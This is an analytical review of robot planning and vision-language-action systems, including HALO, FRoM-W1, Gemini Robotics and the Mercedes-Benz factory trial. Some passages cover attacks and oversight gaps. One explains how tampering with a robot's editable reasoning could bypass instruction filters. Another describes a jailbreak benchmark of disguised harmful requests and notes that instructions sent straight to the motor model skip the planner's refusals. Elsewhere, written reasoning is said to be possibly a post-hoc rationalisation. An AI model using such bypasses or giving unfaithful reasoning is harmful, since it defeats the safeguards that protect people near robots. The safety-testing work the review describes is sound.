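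The difference was larger on a real robot. On three tasks with several stages, the model with a plan succeeded in 35 of 60 trials, compared with 22 for a similar model without one, although the two also used different tokenizers. This result is encouraging because a plan should help most on long tasks.

But neither *Coarse-to-Control* nor Fast-ThinkAct has passed the test that DeepThinkVLA did. The evidence that *Coarse-to-Control* follows its plan consists of a map of where the model attends in the image and a drawing of the planned path. Comparing versions with and without a plan can't show whether the model follows it, because learning to predict a plan might improve the network even if it never uses the plan. It would be more informative to replace the planning tokens with those for another task and leave everything else unchanged. The same test would work for Fast-ThinkAct's six vectors.

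### Supervising a robot through its plan

Written reasoning can help a person find out why a robot failed. Zawalski and colleagues describe a robot that reached for a hammer when someone asked for a screwdriver. Its written reasoning showed that it had labelled the hammer as a screwdriver. They also warn that a policy's actions could differ from its written plan, although in their experience the two usually matched.

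In some systems, the displayed text plays no part in the decision. A separate language model can turn Fast-ThinkAct's six vectors into sentences, but it sometimes invents details. The action model never receives these sentences, so editing them would not change the robot's actions. Displaying the original waypoints from Xie and colleagues would have been similarly misleading, because moving one would have had almost no effect on the arm.

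Even when a policy responds to edits to its reasoning, correcting the reasoning alone may not be enough. DeepThinkVLA succeeded 59% of the time with correct reasoning and a wrong instruction, and 97% when both were correct. A supervisor who notices a misunderstanding should therefore correct the instruction too, if the interface allows it.

A user's edits to the reasoning also have to last. DeepThinkVLA rewrites its reasoning every ten steps, about half a second in LIBERO, and the experiment replaced the text every time. A person can't type that fast, so an interface would have to preserve the correction while letting the robot update the rest of its reasoning, such as where the objects are now.

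Edits to the plan may be least effective in familiar scenes. If a robot has nearly always cleared the whole table, adding "leave the glass" to its plan may not stop it from taking the glass. A developer who tests edits only on unusual requests could miss this problem, as could a user who sees the correct plan on the screen and doesn't watch the robot.

Editable reasoning also creates a security risk. Someone with access to the software between the reasoning and the actions could change what the robot does without altering the instruction or the camera images. Trinh and colleagues point out that the usual safeguards, such as instruction filters and requests for confirmation, don't check the reasoning.

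To train a driving model for faithfulness, Foutter and colleagues built a critic that checks whether the model's reasoning fits the scene, whether its steps are consistent with each other and whether the planned path matches them. Using the critic's score as a reward improved their measure of faithfulness by 18% over training on path accuracy alone, and by 4% over a method that rewards agreement between reasoning and action. It also made the model 1.6 times as responsive to rare situations created by editing the images. These gains are useful but don't prove that the reasoning controls the car, because a changed image can alter the reasoning and the path separately. Foutter and colleagues also acknowledge that perfectly consistent reasoning can still be a rationalisation after the fact.

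Before relying on a plan display, I'd want the developer to replace the object named in the plan with another object in the scene, then report how often the robot goes to the new object. The test should include rooms and tasks common in training. If the robot usually still goes to the original object, the supervisor needs another way to intervene, such as a stop button that doesn't depend on the policy.

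## Humanoid robots that run the whole chain

In a complete humanoid system, a request passes through a planner, a motion generator and a controller that keeps the body upright. The best-documented example is Apple's HALO. *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (Hu, Abuduweili et al., 2026) includes the planner's prompts, the time each part takes and the results of 390 trials on a real robot.

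### One mission from start to finish

HALO runs on a Unitree G1 humanoid with a small desktop computer on its back, so it needs no internet connection. Its three parts work at very different speeds:

| Part | Input | Output | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner (Qwen3.6, 35 billion parameters) | Request, camera image, current plan, height of the pelvis | A plan, then decisions about it | About every 2 seconds |
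| Motion generator | One short phrase and a camera image | Five seconds of poses | About 3 times a second |
| Tracking controller | The poses, depth images, joint and balance sensors | Target angles for 29 joints | 50 times a second |

The example request in HALO's prompts is "Crouch under the table, then sit on the chair". The planner has to answer in a fixed format, with up to eight subtasks from a menu of eleven and one short sentence for the person. Its plan for this request has three subtasks: crouch under the table, walk to the chair, and sit. Walking to the chair wasn't in the request, but the menu's entry for that subtask includes the note "Use before sit".

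The first subtask becomes the phrase "crouch under the table". The generator encodes the phrase together with the camera image and uses flow matching to produce five seconds of motion. A third of a second later, it produces another five seconds from a newer image, so the robot carries out only the beginning of each motion. Every new motion starts with half a second copied from the old one, which prevents a jump between them. Without that overlap, success at sitting in simulation fell from 84% to 24%.

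Meanwhile, the planner keeps checking the camera image and the pelvis height. It may mark a step complete only when the robot has stopped in a stable pose, and for this step the robot must also be upright on the far side of the table. The robot then starts walking. Once the chair is close and in view, the planner moves on to sitting, and it ends the mission when the robot is seated.

If a second table blocks the way to the chair, the planner can add another crouch and then resume the walk. If the robot stops early with a clear path ahead, the planner can repeat the step. It can also rewrite the plan, or ask a person for help if the target goes out of view. Hu and colleagues don't report how often the planner used these options or how often it chose the right one.

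The generator receives only the current phrase, without the original request or the steps that follow. Some different steps in the plan therefore reach it as the same phrase. For example, "go to a person" and "follow a person" both become "walk to the person", and they differ only in when the planner ends the step.

### Single skills and chains

HALO's main result is a 91% success rate over 360 trials in six real environments that the team had neither scanned nor used in training. These trials tested one skill at a time, apparently without the planner. Each skill had 60 trials, and success ranged from 85% for sitting on a chair to 100% for crouching under a table.

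A separate test used the planner and had the robot perform two or three skills in a row. The "expected" columns below give the product of the single skills' success rates, which is the success rate the chain would have if each skill worked as well as it did alone.

| Chain | Expected, simulated | Actual, simulated | Expected, real | Actual, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door, then walk to an object | 89% | 71% | 86% | 100% |
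| Crouch, then sit | 80% | 73% | 85% | 60% |
| Crouch, walk to a box, push it | 87% | 64% | 81% | 50% |

The real robot completed 21 of 30 chains (70%) in a single room. The 95% confidence interval is about 52% to 83%, which doesn't account for differences between rooms. The simulated results were all lower than expected across 500 trials per chain, so the shortfall is probably real.

Hu and colleagues trace many of these failures to the robot's pose at the end of one skill, which is where the next skill has to start. In three of the five failed box-pushing trials, the robot finished its crouch facing away from the box, never brought it into view, and went after other objects. In two of the four failed sitting trials, the robot came out from under the table at an angle and tried to sit on a sofa instead of the chair. As with the pan left with its handle against the wall, one skill ended in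 a state that hindered the next, but here the problem was where the robot was looking.

These failures are hard to assign to one part of the system. The crouch succeeded by its own criteria, and the plan was in the right order. The planner could have asked for help when the box disappeared from view, as its prompt recommends. But it couldn't have told the robot to turn around and look, because the menu has no such subtask. Hu and colleagues suggest adding one. A stronger planner would have had the same menu, though it might have asked a person for help sooner.

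Hu and colleagues describe the planner's division of tasks as robust for these short chains. That seems plausible, but the example request already lists most of its steps in order. They also didn't test other planners, as the HumiAct team did, or publish results with the stronger online models that HALO can call. The trials show that a model small enough to run on the robot can sequence a few familiar skills. They provide little evidence about requests that don't list their steps, such as "get the room ready for guests".

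The team also came across the shortcut that lets a motor policy ignore its instructions. In HALO's training data, a visible chair usually meant that the command was to sit on it. When the team fine-tuned the part of the generator that encodes images and text, the robot began to rely on the image and neglect the command. Replacing the image with a black frame in 30% of training examples corrected this, since the command was then the only clue. (The main system avoids the fine-tuning and keeps that part fixed. These are observations from using the robot, and the team didn't study them systematically.)

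### Chains with less planning

ECHO has no language model for planning, and its generator works directly from CLIP's encoding of the command. The robot can therefore wave when asked to, but no component could work out which movements "greet the visitor" requires. Jia and colleagues also gave the robot a way to get up after a fall. It detects the fall with its balance sensors, then searches a library for a recovery motion that starts from a position similar to its own. After the recovery, no component checks whether the original command still makes sense.

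*FRoM-W1* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) combines the planner and the generator in one network, a version of the language model LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Given the request "Play the role of an elephant!", the model first generates a chain-of-thought that breaks the request into body movements, then generates motion tokens. GPT-4o generated the chains-of-thought in the training data. Unlike HALO's planner, FRoM-W1's planner is open-loop and has no camera.

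The team tested the model with and without the chain-of-thought on HumanML3D captions, using motions that include the hands. They also tested it on captions rewritten in a different style, such as "this dude goes ahead and gives a good kick", and on captions with typing errors.

| Test captions | FID without reasoning | FID with reasoning | Top-1 R-precision without | Top-1 R-precision with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
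| Original | 0.229 | 0.255 | 0.333 | 0.332 |
| Rewritten | 0.455 | 0.355 | 0.210 | 0.225 |
| With typing errors | 0.830 | 0.602 | 0.177 | 0.192 |

The reasoning helps only when the wording is unfamiliar. The last two rows use the same movements as the first, so the model has no new steps to work out, and the benefit must come from translating unfamiliar wording into familiar wording. This is the clearest sign in any of these systems that a planner is paraphrasing the request. Reasoning may also help with requests like the elephant, where the model has to choose the movements, but the team shows those as examples without scores.

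The strong FID scores also need some caution, because matching the text matters more than FID for a robot that is supposed to do what it was asked. T2M-GPT had a much worse FID on the original captions (0.677) but matched the text better, with an R-precision of 0.357. Li and colleagues suspect that training to fit the overall distribution of motions pushes the model towards common, less distinctive ones.

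### From generated motion to possible motion

Some of the gap between generated motion and physically possible motion is there before the generator produces anything. ECHO's motion safety score multiplies separate scores for joint position, speed and acceleration:

$$\text{MSS} = S_{\text{pos}}^{0.5}\; S_{\text{vel}}^{0.3}\; S_{\text{acc}}^{0.2}, \qquad S_k = e^{-100\,v_k}$$

Here $v_k$ is the size of the violation relative to the limit. The score is strict, since a violation of only 0.7% on all three limits lowers it to about 0.5, and the position limit is set at 90% of each joint's range. ECHO's motions score 0.484, while recordings of real people, converted to the robot's proportions, score only 0.546. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from having a robot move like a human, and the generator adds less.

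FRoM-W1 generates motion for a human body, then converts it to robot motion. For each frame, a program searches for joint angles that place the robot's joints as close as possible to the human ones without exceeding the robot's limits. The tracking controller then discards more of the motion, because the version for the real robot learns by default to track only the head and two hands. This probably loses much of what the legs do in a kick or a dance step. To improve accuracy, the team trains the controller further on each motion before the robot performs it. This reduced the position error by 15%, but a robot that needs this training can't respond immediately to a request for a new motion.

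HALO generates training motions with an existing diffusion model, then tries to remove impossible ones using automatic checks for sliding feet, hops and contact with the floor. Even after several retries, 23% of the sitting motions failed at least one essential check, and the training set apparently includes some of these. The controller has to compensate for the remaining flaws. It also receives depth images of the space just ahead, so it can adjust when the seat is not quite where the generated motion puts it. Without those images, success at sitting fell from 84% to 74% in simulation.

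The real robot's motors delivered only 78% to 90% of the commanded stiffness, with a delay of 25 to 30 milliseconds. Correcting the simulator to match reduced the error in following new motions from 26.9% to 10.1%. A controller trained on hard floors also performed poorly on thick carpet, where the feet sank by a centimetre or two and the robot kept shuffling to correct its balance when it didn't need to.

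A controller can also copy a motion accurately without achieving its purpose. When the training reward covered only posture, a robot could perform a perfect push without moving the box, so the team had to add a reward for moving it. That works for skills that developers anticipate. For a new task, the purpose is stated only in the planner's text, and HALO's controller never receives it.

### Planner and motor results at Google DeepMind

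Google DeepMind's 2026 systems keep the division between orchestrator and VLA from Gemini Robotics 1.5. In July, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced a VLA that controls a whole humanoid; earlier versions controlled only the upper body. In the main demonstration, someone asks Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 to put a watering can in a green bin on a bottom shelf. The robot walks to a table, picks up the can, carries it to the shelves and puts it in the bin.

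The demonstration shows that the system can turn that sentence into a coordinated sequence of walking, grasping and placing. The announcement doesn't include the number of attempts, so the success rate is unknown. Viewers also can't tell whether the robot had practised with that can and shelf. Parada acknowledges that the robots still need to move faster, which viewers could easily miss in a short video.

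The planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, came with actual measurements. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report two tests of whether it can follow a task on video:

- **Progress:** the model sorts each frame into one of five levels, from 0–20% complete to 80–100%. It was right 57.4% of the time, where guessing would give 20% if the levels were equally common.
- **Timing:** the model finds the frame in which a key event happens. Its accuracy was 91.3%, and it was off by 0.96 seconds on average.

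ER 2 estimated progress better than earlier versions and competing models, but its score of 57.4% is still a weak basis for deciding that a step is finished. A planner that judges a step to be 90% complete when it is only 70% complete might leave a light bulb loose. A one-second error is harmless when a robot is tying a trash bag, but could cause it to overfill a cup of coffee.

Hansen and Xu also tested ER 2 as an orchestrator with a real VLA, a simulated VLA and a person operating the robot by remote control. It did better than its predecessor, ER 1.6, in all three tests. The remote-control test is useful because a skilled person makes few motor errors, so most of the remaining failures should come from the planner. Hi Robot's test used the opposite arrangement, in which a person planned and a VLA controlled the robot's movements.

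Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced in November, is a new VLA, so its results are mostly about movement. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese report on the announcement, the company tested it on more than 200 real tasks. Success rose by 30% to 100% relative to an earlier model, depending on the type of task. A relative rise of 100% could mean going from 40% to 80% or from 5% to 10%, so the individual results are more informative. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists three:

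| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging cup and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |

These are large improvements in about the time it takes to publish a paper. But the model misses the dustpan half the time, which is hard to reconcile with the "human-level dexterity" described on Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*.

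### The Mercedes-Benz trial

The best-known result for 2.5 combines planning and movement. In a trial with Mercedes-Benz on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed, with a 96% success rate. A Gemini Robotics ER model tracked the workflow, and 2.5 controlled the arms and hands.

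凤凰网 notes that the company describes the trial as a proof of concept and hasn't disclosed how many attempts it involved, how long they took or how fast the line was moving. The number of attempts matters because a 96% success rate would have a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 99% over 25 attempts, but about 95% to 97% over 1,000.

What counts as an attempt matters even more. If 96% is the rate for single brackets and errors are independent, the robot would complete a set of ten without a mistake only about two-thirds of the time. If 96% is the rate for complete sets, the robot is far more reliable. The published details also don't include how many times a person had to step in.

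The result can't be credited to either model alone, since both were running and the company hasn't published a breakdown of the failures. The planner probably had the easier job, because the line fixes the order of the brackets. The planner only has to keep track of its place in that order, which takes less planning than working out how to clean a kitchen.

宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, quotes Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, as saying that the robot's performance improved markedly after a few weeks of further training and dropped only slightly on the real line. This is encouraging for factories, where a few weeks of preparation for one job may well be worthwhile, but it is weaker evidence about homes, where the jobs and objects keep changing.

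One advantage of a company trial over most academic tests is that the company doesn't fully control the conditions on a working production line, such as lighting, worn parts and the people nearby. But to learn how well the robot copes with these conditions, outsiders would need to know the number of attempts, the rules for counting a success and what failures occurred.

### Danger, refusal and asking for help

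A feasible plan can still be dangerous. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, a test of whether models recognise physical hazards, such as a box too heavy to lift or a hot drink handed to a child. They used generative models to turn reports of real injuries and operating rules for robots into realistic images and videos, some of which show a safe situation becoming unsafe. The model under test has to identify the risk, reason about it and decide when to intervene.

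Basing the scenes on injury reports is sensible because it ties them to real accidents without staging any. But generated video may make hazards look more obvious than they would on a robot's own camera, where the robot's arm might hide the child. A model that only processes video also has no task to finish, whereas an orchestrator serving coffee has to detect the child while checking whether the cup is upright.

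Jindal and colleagues also trained models to reason explicitly about a particular robot's limits, which developers supply as instructions. This is useful because a plan that is safe for one robot can be unsafe for another. For example, a strong arm could lift a full cooking pot that would pull a lighter humanoid off balance.

ASIMOV-Agentic, which Google DeepMind released with Gemini Robotics 2, tests whether a model acts on danger rather than only recognising it. The model is an orchestrator that directs a VLA. It has to refuse unsafe actions, predict whether a task is physically possible, monitor the surroundings, and ask a person when it is uncertain.

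An orchestrator that refused everything would never approve an unsafe action, and one that asked about every step would never guess wrongly, but neither would be useful. A good score on refusing and asking is therefore meaningful only if the orchestrator also rarely refuses or asks unnecessarily on ordinary requests. HALO's failures show why it is difficult to ask at the right time. Its planner had an option to ask for help and instructions to use it, but the robot still tried to sit on the wrong piece of furniture. The planner would have had to recognise that it had lost track of the chair, which is hard when a sofa, also a plausible place to sit, is in the middle of the image.

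Stopping for people is a simpler rule, but the robot has to react quickly. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halted a humanoid when someone came near and resumed only when the area was clear. HALO's planner takes about 1.5 seconds per decision when it shares its processor with the motion generator. A robot walking slowly, at half a metre per second, would travel more than 70 centimetres in that time. ER 2 is built for faster responses, but Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that its feature for stopping near people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Factories will still need conventional sensors that stop the robot without waiting for a language model.

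People may also try to get a planner to do something dangerous. ASIMOV-Jailbreak, released with 2.5, contains hundreds of harmful requests disguised as normal ones. Gemini Robotics ER 2 resisted 82% of them, and Gemini 4 Argon, a newer general model, resisted 99.5%. These scores apply to the planners, not to 2.5, the VLA that moves the robot. Anyone who could send instructions directly to the VLA would bypass the planner's refusals.
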